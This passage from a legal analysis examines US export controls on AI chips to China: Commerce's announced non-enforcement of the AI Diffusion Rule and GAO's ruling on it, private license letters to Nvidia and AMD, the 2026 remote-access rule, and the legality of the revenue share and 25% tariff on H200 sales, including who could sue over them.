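| IEEPA | An agency must justify its decision in court, but the APA does not cover the President's own orders | The judge can see everything, and the challenger usually sees the unclassified part | Yes, under the APA or the Constitution | Two months for app bans, two years or more for most asset and sanctions cases |
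| Section 1260H | The Department must publish a justification for each company | The judge can see everything, and the company sees the unclassified part | Yes, under the APA, but the Department can relist | Six to eight weeks for Xiaomi and WuXi, 22 months and continuing for DJI |
| CFIUS | An owner of US property must receive notice and the unclassified evidence | The judges can see secret evidence privately | For unfair procedure, but not for the President's findings | 22 months for Ralls |
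| Defense Production Act | Regulations normally need public comment, but a priority order needs no published reasons | Usually only the agency and the supplier see an order | Probably, under the APA | Few cases; *Youngstown*, about a seizure outside the Act, took 55 days |

A company's place on the Pentagon's list depends largely on facts that already exist, such as who owns its shares. A judge needs no military training to see that owning 5.32% of a fund is different from owning 5.32% of a company. A chip license depends much more on forecasts. BIS has to estimate whether the buyer will pass chips to the army, how much they would speed up a rival's AI program, and whether a refusal would push China to build its own chips. No document in the file could prove such forecasts right or wrong, so a court could review only BIS's reasoning. Of these cases, the Anthropic designation came closest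 to a forecast, since it concerned what a supplier might do in a future conflict, and the courts disagreed about it.

Part of a license decision is factual, though. BIS has to establish how powerful the chip is, who owns the buyer, and whether shipments to China stay below half of those to American customers. A judge could check these points as Boasberg checked the fund's portfolio.

As in the IEEPA cases, none of these plaintiffs challenged an approval. Major arms sales also depend on forecasts about the buyer, and Congress gave itself a chance to object to those sales before delivery.

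## What happens when chip policy is made by press release or private letter?

The lawsuits over listings, sanctions and seizures all began with a formal decision that a judge could read. Since 2025 Commerce has changed chip policy in ways that give judges and members of Congress much less to examine. It announced in a press release that it would not enforce one of its own regulations. It told Nvidia and AMD privately that certain chips now needed licenses. In November 2026 it put a major rule on remote computing into force before the public could comment.

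### A regulation that Commerce stopped enforcing

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions for buyers and countries that BIS trusted. It also controlled exports of model weights for the first time. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the weight controls covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule took effect at once, but BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it and a year for the rest.

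On May 13, 2025, two days before the first deadline, Commerce announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive." It promised to repeal and replace the rule. The web version of the press release described the repeal as "announced," while the PDF described it as "initiated," and Commerce later stood by "initiated."

A federal regulation remains law until the agency repeals it with another published rule. In February 2026, BIS sent a rule replacing parts of this one to the White House for review, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS completed the repeal on November 19, 2026. The license requirements therefore stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for 18 months after the department publicly disowned them.

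This caused a practical problem because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved an older control, the November 2023 license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies' sites in other countries, to a different section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). Exporters began asking BIS whether the requirement still applied. If the Shenzhen cloud company had ordered its processors through a Malaysian subsidiary in early 2026, a cautious seller would have applied for a license, but a bolder one could have argued that the requirement now appeared only in text that Commerce had promised not to enforce.

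BIS said on May 31, 2026, that its 2023 license requirement had applied all along. Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the rollback of the Diffusion Rule. Quartz (2026) relayed Reuters' reporting on whether Chinese firms had used overseas subsidiaries to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200, without licenses. A BIS spokesperson said the bureau had only clarified existing requirements, and Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump officials disputed there had ever been a gap. They may be right about the law, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that a seller willfully broke a requirement whose existence BIS had to confirm a year later.

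### The Congressional Review Act

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General before the rule can take effect. The Comptroller General heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The agency must include the rule's text, a short description and the proposed effective date.

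Congress then has 60 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval under a fast procedure that prevents a Senate filibuster. If the resolution becomes law, the rule has no force and the agency may not issue another in substantially the same form without new legislation. The President can veto the resolution, and usually would if the rule came from the same administration.

The Congressional Review Act still applies to export controls, because ECRA exempts them from only parts of the APA. BIS therefore has to send its chip rules to Congress even when it skips public comment.

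The Act borrows the APA's broad definition of a rule, which covers most agency statements that set or explain policy for the future. It then leaves out three kinds:

- rules of particular applicability, which apply to specific parties;
- rules about an agency's management or personnel;
- rules about how an agency organizes its work and procedures, provided they make no substantial difference to outsiders' rights or duties.

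### Why GAO treated non-enforcement as a rule

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the Act covered Commerce's announcement. GAO answered on May 12, 2026, in decision B-337935, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

GAO first checked the announcement against the definition. Commerce had made a statement that applied to every exporter, concerned future conduct, and changed policy. One possible objection was that ECRA gives its powers to the President, who is not an agency. GAO replied that ECRA has the President act primarily through Commerce, and that Commerce had used its own statutory authority instead of merely passing on a presidential order.

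Commerce mainly argued that it had taken no final action, because the press release only began the process of repealing the rule. It cited *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018), in which the D.C. Circuit held that an agency action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO answered that this test determines when a private party may sue, not when Congress may review a rule.

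GAO has its own way of separating interim steps from settled decisions, and it applied it to each part of the press release. It agreed with Commerce about the planned repeal, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the regulation and Congress had nothing to review yet. The instruction to enforcement staff, however, was already complete. Commerce had not asked for comments on it, issued it as a draft or identified any later step that would finish it. GAO contrasted this with draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2024, which the institute had published for comment and planned to revise.

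The last question was whether an exception applied. The announcement covered all exporters, so it was not a rule of particular applicability, and it clearly concerned more than personnel. The third exception was harder. Commerce argued that it had only decided how to use its enforcement discretion, and cited two earlier decisions in which GAO had found no reviewable rule. One concerned the Justice Department's 2018 "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting people who crossed the border illegally, and the other concerned the end of a program that returned some migrants to Mexico while their cases were pending. GAO distinguished both because neither action had changed the migrants' legal rights or obligations.

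GAO concluded that exporters' obligations had changed because the Diffusion Rule's licensing and reporting duties no longer applied in practice. It compared the case with one from January 2026, in which the National Credit Union Administration had used a press statement to drop a requirement that some credit unions report their overdraft fee income. GAO also quoted Commerce's prediction that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties."

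This distinction is open to criticism, since the Diffusion Rule stayed on the books just as the immigration laws did. GAO's stronger point is that Commerce had set aside every duty in the rule, for everyone, with no end date. By contrast, when the Education Department gave student-loan borrowers a 12-month grace period, they still owed their payments and interest kept growing, and GAO found that the exception applied. An administration could use this difference by announcing only that some violations were a low priority, and GAO might then treat the announcement as ordinary discretion, even if the practical result was nearly the same.

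### What the decision changed

GAO cannot compel Commerce to act. The law firm Pillsbury noted that BIS had not submitted the press release to Congress or indicated whether it would. If GAO was right, the non-enforcement policy never lawfully took effect and officials should have been enforcing the rule. But the Congressional Review Act bars judicial review of omissions under it, and most courts have read that bar broadly.

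Ordinary administrative law would not have helped much either. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. It left open whether they can review a general policy of abandoning the agency's duties, which is close to what Commerce did. A challenger would need the APA to make that argument, but ECRA exempts export control decisions from APA review.

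The decision was more useful to Congress. Under Senate practice, a GAO finding that something is a rule can substitute for the agency's missing report, which lets senators use the fast procedure. Congress did this in 2018, when it canceled a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on car loans that GAO had found to be a rule. President Trump signed that resolution, but the bulletin dated from the Obama administration. Signing a resolution against the 2025 press release would have meant rejecting his own policy.

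Exporters still faced some legal risk. The limitations period under ECRA is five years, so a later administration could in principle pursue a company for shipping without a license that the Diffusion Rule required. Pillsbury also pointed to General Prohibition 10, which forbids companies to deal in goods when they know that an export violation has occurred. A company would reply that it had relied on a public promise, and I expect most officials would accept that, though it is odd for a company's legal safety to depend on a press release.

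The eventual repeal did not match the announcement. Morrison Foerster pointed out that BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's license exception for advanced chip manufacturing and its worldwide extension of the direct product rule for AI chips. Exporters could not have learned from the 2025 press release which parts would remain in force.

### Private letters

Several provisions of the export regulations let BIS tell a company that a particular kind of sale needs a license because the goods might be put to a forbidden use, such as in a Chinese supercomputer. Lawyers call the notice an *"is informed" letter*. The company must comply as soon as BIS informs it, and BIS does not normally publish the letter.

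Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits that BIS published in 2023, so it could sell the chip in China without a license. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it now needed one. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*, Nvidia told investors that the government cited the risk that its chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China," and later said the requirement would last indefinitely. AMD told investors that its MI308 faced the same restriction and that it would apply for licenses but had no assurance of getting them.

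Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments, though the actual charge was $4.5 billion. AMD expected a charge of up to about $800 million. The public learned of the licensing requirement quickly because securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about losses of that size. A privately owned chip designer might not have disclosed it.

BIS has used such letters before. It sent notices to Nvidia and AMD in late August 2022, and on October 7 it released a rule that set out the controls for everyone, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes. Those letters stopped shipments while officials finished the rule. BIS issued no comparable rule between the April 2025 letters and August, when it began approving H20 sales again on terms that included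 a payment to the government.

The letters are useful because they leave buyers no time to stockpile and let BIS respond to a new product without rewriting the thresholds for the whole industry. The case for secrecy was weak for the H20, though, because any buyer who followed the news knew that a control was possible. Several lawmakers had already called for restrictions on the chip, and the AI developer Anthropic had urged the White House to act the month before.

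A letter to one company also seems to fall outside the Congressional Review Act, because the Act excludes rules of particular applicability. GAO describes these as rules addressed to an identified party that take account of that party's circumstances. The H20 letter was addressed to Nvidia, but the stated concern was what a Chinese supercomputer could do with the chip. Nvidia's filing described the requirement as covering any other chip with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, and Commerce told reporters that it applied to the H20, the MI308 "and their equivalents." A control defined by performance looks much like an entry on the Commerce Control List. Under the reasoning in B-337935, a senator could fairly argue that BIS had issued a general rule in two letters.

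Nvidia did not sue. To win, it would have needed to show that BIS had broken a clear prohibition in ECRA, and the statute gives Commerce broad power to require licenses. The company could probably have appealed to the Under Secretary, but talking to the White House was more promising.

### A rule in force before anyone could comment

An *interim final rule* has full legal force while the agency collects comments on it. Most agencies need a good reason to issue one, but ECRA frees BIS from that requirement. BIS has issued most of its main chip controls as interim final rules, including the Diffusion Rule.

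The November 2026 rule on remote access closed a gap that BIS itself had created. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS repeated that view in 2014.

The new rule requires a license to sell the chips if the seller knows that they will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. About 760 H200s have that combined rating. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together data centers that operate as a linked whole, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after buying the chips. BIS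 exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers use.

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and the comment period runs until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain a license. After comments close, BIS would have about four weeks to read them and change the rule before that deadline.

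The past practice of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggests that it will take longer. BIS asked for comments on its October 2022 controls and responded a year later, in another interim final rule. Comments had even less influence on the September 2025 rule that extended the Entity List to affiliates. BIS gave the public 30 days to comment, according to its *News and Updates*. It suspended the rule in November, but as part of a trade truce with China.

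The remote-access rule also includes BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "contestable," but operators that had relied on the 2009 opinion had no chance to contest them before BIS put them in a regulation.

### Who wrote it

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their regulations, though departments often comment on each other's drafts and a President may tell Commerce which policy to follow.

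Outside drafting probably does not make the rule unlawful. Commerce issued the rule under its own name, and ECRA does not appear to contain the clear prohibition on outside drafting that a challenger would need. GAO's reasoning also suggests that the rule counts as Commerce's own under the Congressional Review Act, because Commerce used its statutory authority to issue it.

The effect on oversight is more serious. Congress gave this work to Commerce, so congressional committees receive notices from Commerce and question its officials. If a member asks the Under Secretary why the threshold is 12 million, he can reply that someone else chose it. National Security Council staff, who advise the President, seldom testify. The D.C. Circuit held in 1996 that the council is not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so a request for its drafts would fail. The comment period also works less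 well, because companies are writing to BIS about text that BIS says it did not write.

ECRA's division of labor also has a practical purpose. BIS employs the engineers and licensing officers who know how chips are used and how sellers evade controls. The Treasury has relevant experience, since its sanctions and investment rules depend on tracing who ultimately owns a company. But it leads many of the trade talks with China, and Congress might reasonably want to keep the design of security controls somewhat separate from those talks.

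### Was the speed necessary?

There was a strong case for acting at once on new shipments, because publishing a draft first would have given data center operators time to buy thousands of chips and sign up Chinese customers. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes that China had used "for years."

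That phrase also raises the question of why BIS had no time for comments. Its position on remote computing was 17 years old, and the industry expected a change. BIS could have restricted new shipments immediately and taken comments before acting on matters where surprise had no benefit. These include the treatment of existing data centers, which received 90 days anyway, and the repeal of a rule that BIS had never enforced.

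### Scores on the four tests

| Method | Reasons | Record | Reversal | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced non-enforcement | Fair: Commerce gave broad policy grounds in public | Poor: no public list shows what companies shipped without a license | Poor: Commerce can reverse it, Congress needs the President's signature or a veto override, and courts can almost certainly do nothing | Poor: GAO ruled a year after the policy began |
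| "Is informed" letter | Poor: the company gets a brief reason and the public gets none | Poor: the letter is private unless the company discloses it | Fair: the company can appeal inside Commerce or lobby, but the Congressional Review Act may not apply | Fair: BIS can withdraw a letter in a day, though H20 approvals took four months |
| Interim final rule | Good: BIS publishes an explanation with the text | Fair: the text and comments are public, but the drafting history may not be | Fair: BIS can amend it and Congress can disapprove it, but courts have only ultra vires and constitutional review | Poor: BIS took a year to respond to the 2022 comments |

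I think non-enforcement is the worst of the three, even though a letter is more secret. Nvidia knew what BIS had done, had billions of dollars at stake and had a strong reason to press for a reversal. Companies that gained from non-enforcement had no reason to complain, and the first formal challenge came from a senator six months later.

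## Can the government charge for a chip license, and who could sue?

Nvidia bargained with the White House rather than sue over the April 2025 letter that stopped its H20 sales to China. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license the H20 and AMD's MI308 for China and expected 15% of the revenue in return. For the more powerful H200, it replaced the revenue share with a 25% tariff. ECRA bans fees on license applications and the Constitution bans taxes on exports, so both arrangements are legally vulnerable. As of early December 2026, though, nobody appears to have asked a court to cancel either one.

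### From a share of revenue to a tariff

President Trump said of the August deal that if he was going to grant the licenses, he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to "pay us as a country something." The Lawfare essay *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) quotes the remark as evidence that the payment had nothing to do with security.

Nvidia never paid the 15%. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators under oath on December 2, 2026, that he had refused because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing." Nvidia told investors that it had earned about $60 million from H20 sales under the August licenses, so the 15% came to only about $9 million.

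*Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports Huang's testimony that Trump opened the H200 negotiation at 50%, and that Huang countered with 15% and accepted when Trump chose 25%. AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026) adds that Huang had warned Trump that 25% would make the sales unviable. When Trump announced the 25% on December 8, 2025, he did not make clear what it was a percentage of. He said the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and others.

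In January 2026 the administration created a way to collect the money. The BIS rule that opened case-by-case review for H200-class chips also requires a US laboratory to test them before export. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so exporters would otherwise have no reason to bring most of them into the country. On January 14, the day before the BIS rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on the chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a President restrict imports that threaten national security.

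The tariff covers very few products. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), it applies to chips in two bands of total processing performance, each paired with a range of memory bandwidth. The first band, 14,000 to 17,500, includes the H200, and the second, 20,800 to 21,100, includes AMD's MI325X. The H20 falls below both. The President also exempted chips for American data centers, startups, research, repairs, public agencies, and consumer and industrial uses, and let the Commerce Secretary add more exemptions. An H200 for a large data center in Virginia therefore enters duty-free, while one on its way to Shenzhen is subject to the 25% tariff.

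Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls this a workaround. In EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026), he links it to Tim Teter's view that the H20 payment was unlawful. The published testimony supports his account of Teter's view. Meeks infers that this view led officials to choose a tariff, and the order of events fits that inference.

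### What each version takes from a $1 billion sale

At $25,000 each, a $1 billion order is 40,000 H200s. The government's take depends on what it applies the percentage to.

| Version | What the rate applies to | Government receives | Nvidia keeps, before its own costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% share, August 2025 | $1 billion in revenue | $150 million | $850 million |
| 25% share, if the December 2025 announcement meant revenue | $1 billion in revenue | $250 million | $750 million |
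| 25% tariff, if customs values the chips at the full sale price | $1 billion import value | $250 million | $750 million |
| 25% tariff, if customs values them at $400 million | $400 million import value | $100 million | $900 million |

Customs law normally values goods at the price a buyer paid when the seller shipped them to the United States. If that is the Chinese customer's price, the tariff matches a 25% revenue share. If it is the price Nvidia paid its manufacturers, the tariff could be much smaller. The $400 million in the table is only an illustration.

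A tariff also shifts risk to Nvidia, which would owe a revenue share only after a sale but owes a tariff when the chips enter the United States, even if Chinese customs officials later turn them away. Importers can usually reclaim 99% of the duty on goods they later export, so the tariff would raise little money from chips bound for China unless it is excluded from that refund.

### The ban on license fees

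Section 4815(c) of ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with" applying for a license or with BIS's handling of the application. The 15% share looks like such a fee if the government made it a condition of the licenses, and Trump's remark suggests it did.

The government has two reasonable replies. It could argue that Congress only meant to stop BIS from charging for paperwork, and that a payment on later sales comes after BIS has finished considering the application. It could also point out that no one has charged a fee, since Nvidia received its licenses and shipped chips without paying. The second reply is stronger, because the broad phrase "in connection with" weakens the first, but it works only as long as the government does not collect.

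The tariff is harder to fit under the ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out both sides. Opponents can say that section 4815(c) covers a charge under another statute if the charge is really the price of a license. The timing and the tariff announcement both support them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that Trump tied the tariff to his earlier promise to allow H200 sales in return for 25%. Defenders can answer that the tariff and the license cover different chips, since the tariff might apply to some chips that stay in the United States and would not apply to a chip made in Arizona and licensed for China. No court has interpreted section 4815(c).

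Dong thinks the government has merely moved collection of the charge from licensing to customs, which is a fair description of the economics. Whether that argument wins in court depends on the kind of lawsuit. A challenger to BIS's licensing still has to show that the agency broke a clear and mandatory prohibition. FedEx and Changji Esquel could not find one, but Section 4815(c) is that sort of prohibition and would probably be clear enough to defeat a direct charge. For the tariff, a judge would first have to decide how broadly to read the section's phrase "in connection with", and under the clear-prohibition test, doubt favors the government.

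Dong also argues that a charge meant to raise revenue is a tax, which only Congress can authorize. In 1974 the Supreme Court distinguished an agency's fee for a service, which reflects the service's value to the recipient, from a tax for general revenue. The argument is strong against the 15% share, which no statute authorized. Its strength against the tariff depends on Section 232, where Congress did authorize duties.

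### The Export Clause

The Export Clause of the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State." The clause binds Congress as well as the President, so Congress could repeal section 4815(c) but could not authorize a tax on exports.

The Supreme Court has enforced the clause strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the government had taxed the premiums on insurance covering IBM's exports because the insurers were foreign. The tax covered many kinds of foreign insurance, not just insurance on exports, but the Court held by six votes to two that the government could not apply it to insurance on goods on their way abroad. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), exporters challenged a federal harbor charge of 0.125% of the value of their cargo. The government called it a *user fee*, a payment for a service, which the clause allows. The justices unanimously disagreed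 because the value of a ship's cargo does not measure how much the ship uses a harbor.

A charge of 25% of a chip's value fails the *U.S. Shoe* test even more plainly. A laboratory's work does not cost more because the chip sells for more, and the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the administration claims to be charging for a service. The clause does allow some general taxes. For example, the Court has let the government tax the net income of a company that mostly exports, because that tax does not fall on the goods or on shipping them.

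The Export Clause may not cover the H20 deal. Those chips went from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States, so they were arguably never "exported from any State." Dong concedes that some cases favor the government on this point and that the Supreme Court has not settled it. H200s bound for China do leave from the United States, because BIS requires them to be tested there. That requirement lets customs officers tax the chips when they enter the country, but it also gives challengers their best constitutional argument.

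The government's best reply is that the tariff is an import duty, not an export tax. It is due when the chips enter the United States, wherever they go next, and it does not apply to American-made chips. Some American buyers may also owe it, which would make it look less like a charge on exports. Mayer Brown notes that the proclamation counts a facility as a US data center only if it has more than 100 megawatts of new AI load, so a smaller operator would need one of the other exemptions.

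That reply is weaker than it sounds, because the Supreme Court has said that the clause protects goods from a tax imposed "because of their intended exportation," and the President exempted nearly every chip that will stay in the United States. A court that followed *IBM* and *U.S. Shoe* would have good grounds to strike down the tariff on chips that enter the country only for testing before they go to China. The government's power over export licenses would not justify the tariff, since the majority in *Learning Resources* treated a power to regulate exports as separate from a power to tax them.

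### Section 232

Section 232 lets the President "adjust the imports" of a product after the Commerce Secretary finds that those imports threaten national security. The Supreme Court upheld import fees under Section 232 in 1976, so the 25% rate is not itself a problem, but it is unclear whether this tariff adjusts imports at all.

The Secretary found that the United States makes too few semiconductors and depends on foreign suppliers. A tariff on chips that pass through a laboratory and are then re-exported does not reduce that dependence, and the chips Americans depend on are mostly exempt. The Congressional Research Service raises the objection that the government may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs." It also notes that the administration announced the first version of the arrangement four months before the Secretary reported, and that the report was apparently still unpublished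 in March 2026.

Defenders can argue that Nvidia could avoid the tariff by making the chips in the United States, so the tariff rewards domestic production. They can also rely on the courts' habit of deferring to Presidents on trade, although *Loper Bright* may have weakened it. The Court of International Trade, which would hear the case, has looked only for a clear misreading of the statute, a serious procedural error or action outside the President's authority. In 2019 it acknowledged that a President could use Section 232 for some other purpose and such narrow review might not reveal it. Challengers would do better to lead with an Export Clause claim, which does not depend on the President's reasons for finding a threat.

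### Companies that pay the charge

A plaintiff needs *standing*, which requires an injury that the government caused and that a court can remedy. The remedy is the difficult part here, because a court could cancel only the charge, which would help whoever pays it, or cancel the licenses too, which would help people harmed when Chinese companies get the chips.

Nvidia has the simplest case because it can show a customs bill that the government issued and a judge can order refunded. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the government might refuse a winning seller its next license. Huang told lawmakers that access to China was "a big gift" to Nvidia, put that market at about $100 billion a year, and said the company would "of course comply" with a 25% fee on its stronger Blackwell chips. On those figures, Nvidia would give up $25 billion a year to keep $75 billion. Importers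 generally have two years to sue in the trade court, so Nvidia could wait and claim a refund once it had less to lose.

Chinese buyers could argue that the charge raises their prices. Dong notes that the Supreme Court has allowed customers to challenge taxes on their suppliers, but thinks Tencent or Alibaba would rather pay extra than risk their supply.

A company without a China license may be a better plaintiff. According to Mayer Brown, the tariff also applies to companies that bring covered chips into the United States before selling them to customers in any other country. A Texas manufacturer that builds H200s into servers for a German hospital group, for example, would owe the tariff but have no China license to protect. A refund would fully remedy its injury, and it could raise both Export Clause and Section 232 arguments. Such companies may be rare, since the H200 is an aging chip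 and a manufacturer can move assembly abroad to avoid the tariff. Many would also hesitate to upset Nvidia, their supplier, or BIS, which licenses some of their other sales.

### Companies that lose when China gets chips

Dong argues that many other companies could sue. Dong reasons that Trump granted the licenses in exchange for the payments, so anyone harmed by the licenses can trace the harm to an illegal condition. If a court struck down the condition, the licenses would end too.

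The last step is the weakest because BIS changed its review policy in a separate rule that does not mention the fee. If a judge canceled only the tariff, Nvidia could keep its licenses and sell at lower prices, leaving its rivals worse off. A plaintiff would need to persuade the judge that the President would not have allowed the sales without the fee. Huang's sworn account of the negotiations helps with that, and courts do not always require proof that officials would decide differently after correcting an error. But a judge might still find the prediction about the President too speculative.

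The candidates differ in how well they can show the other elements:

- Rival chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon sell AI chips in China, so new competition from the H200 is an obvious injury. Dong considers theirs the most straightforward case. But Beijing has done much to protect them already. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that Chinese customs officials said in January 2026 that H200s were "not permitted" to enter, and Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) found no sales by late February. Nvidia later shipped relatively few before shipments stopped, according to Evans (2026), in *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*. Huawei is also on the Entity List, and it would be asking an American court to keep American chips out of China.
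- Cloud providers rent computing power to Chinese companies that cannot buy enough chips. ByteDance, for example, uses Amazon for running models and Oracle for training them. If ByteDance could buy H200s, it might rent less. This is a concrete loss, and a provider could prove it with a canceled contract. Since BIS's remote-access rule took effect in November 2026, however, a provider would have to show which of the two policies cost it the business.
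- AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the Chinese companies that BIS cleared to buy the chips. The chain of causation is longer for them. The chips have to arrive, improve a rival's models and draw customers away, and each step depends on other people's choices. The remedy is also poor, because a court could stop future shipments but could not retrieve chips already running in China.
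- American chip buyers could say that Chinese orders delayed their own or raised the price. H200s and Nvidia's newer chips compete for the same TSMC production lines, so a buyer of Blackwell chips could be affected as well. An ordinary purchase order with a missed delivery date would be good evidence, and a halt to Chinese shipments could help. The government would answer that Nvidia had to certify that no American customer would wait longer. A buyer could reply that BIS demanded the certificate because the risk was real, but it cannot see the certificate, since licensing files are confidential.

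*Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025) would help all four groups somewhat. The Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge federal approval of California's vehicle rules because reducing gasoline use would predictably reduce their sales. A plaintiff can therefore rely on ordinary market reasoning instead of proving how each customer will behave. That reasoning is more convincing for a delayed chip order than for the effect of extra computing power on a Chinese AI model two years later.

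American buyers have the best claim of the four if one can document a delay. But they are among Nvidia's most dependent customers, and few would want to file a suit against the interests of the company that decides when their chips arrive. A trade association could sue instead if at least one member had standing. Dong suggests the Semiconductor Industry Association, but its members include Nvidia and AMD.

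### States

Nvidia, AMD and Intel have their headquarters in California, which taxes corporate profits. Dong argues that the payment reduces those profits and therefore the state's tax revenue. The tax is the company's net income times the share of its sales in the state times the tax rate. If a company paid a $250 million charge on a $1 billion sale and made 10% of its sales in California, the state would lose about $2.2 million at its 8.84% rate.

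The Supreme Court accepts the loss of specific tax revenues as an injury, but it warned in 2023 that a federal policy's indirect effects on state budgets are a weaker basis for suing. The government would also argue that California gained overall, because without the deal there would have been no sale to tax. The state could answer that it objects only to the charge. Removing the charge would then remedy the state's injury more directly than the rivals', unless the government responded by refusing the licenses.

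States are willing to fight tariffs. Law360's *25 States Sue Trump Over 3rd Round Of Global Tariffs* reports that California and 24 other states challenged the administration's later duties on nearly all trading partners. Axios' *Small businesses launch new Trump tariff challenge* (2026) reports that small businesses, including the toymaker Learning Resources, also sued over new import taxes. Those taxes raised costs for thousands of American importers who had received nothing in return, while the chip tariff falls mainly on companies that asked for permission to export.

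### The Delaware suit

The closest thing to a court challenge to the payments was a lawsuit that two Nvidia stockholders filed against the company in Delaware on January 14, 2026 (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). They argued that the payment agreements were unlawful under ECRA, but they asked only for company records.

A Delaware judge can grant such a request if stockholders show a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing, without deciding whether ECRA was broken. If the records revealed a problem, the stockholders could later sue the directors on the company's behalf, and a judge might then have to interpret section 4815(c). Tim Teter's testimony makes that less likely for the H20, because Nvidia can hardly have suffered damages from a payment it did not make. A suit over the tariff is more promising in principle, but the directors could say the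 company paid a customs bill that was legally due at the time.

### When the payer wants the license

A company denied a license by BIS has a motive to sue but little chance of winning. A challenge to the chip payments would have a stronger legal basis, because Section 4815(c) is one of the few firm commands in ECRA and the Export Clause is one of the firmest in the Constitution. But those with the clearest injury have less reason to sue, because they benefit from the arrangement.

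Charging for a license makes its approval even harder to challenge. The exporter gains sales and the Treasury gains revenue, so both have a reason to defend the deal. Officials who must weigh a security risk also have a financial reason to discount it. A danger to national security does not by itself give anyone standing to sue, because courts do not hear complaints about an injury that everyone shares equally.

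The lawsuit most likely to succeed would not address that danger either. A judge who ruled for a taxed exporter would order a refund, and the chips would still go to China, at a lower price. The court would not consider whether the sales were safe, because ECRA exempts BIS's judgment on that question from ordinary review. Enforcing the fee ban would still be worthwhile because it would remove one bad reason for granting a license, but it would not test whether legitimate reasons justified the license.

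The Congressional Research Service concluded in March that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response may in practice determine whether the executive can make deals like this one.

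## What can Congress and the public find out and stop under present law?

ECRA keeps most licensing information from the public but makes an exception for Congress, which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Brian Mast both used in 2026. Most of what the public knows about which Chinese companies BIS cleared to buy AI chips comes from Mast's use of it. It is much harder for Congress to stop a chip deal than to learn about one, because stopping it would usually take a law, which the President can veto.

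### What ECRA keeps secret, and from whom

ECRA's confidentiality rule, 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h), requires BIS to withhold information it receives in connection with a license application, an investigation or a reporting duty. This includes the application, the license and the decision, and a Freedom of Information Act request cannot compel their release. The Secretary of Commerce may still publish the information if he decides that releasing it is in the national interest, so Secretary Howard Lutnick could have disclosed the H200 approvals at any time.

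Some secrecy is reasonable, because an application can reveal a seller's customers, volumes and technical details to its competitors, and companies might tell BIS less if they expected the information to be published.

Congress set different terms for itself:

- A committee "of appropriate jurisdiction" may see any information obtained under the export rules if its chairman or its ranking minority member asks. The ranking minority member is the senior member from the party that does not control the committee.
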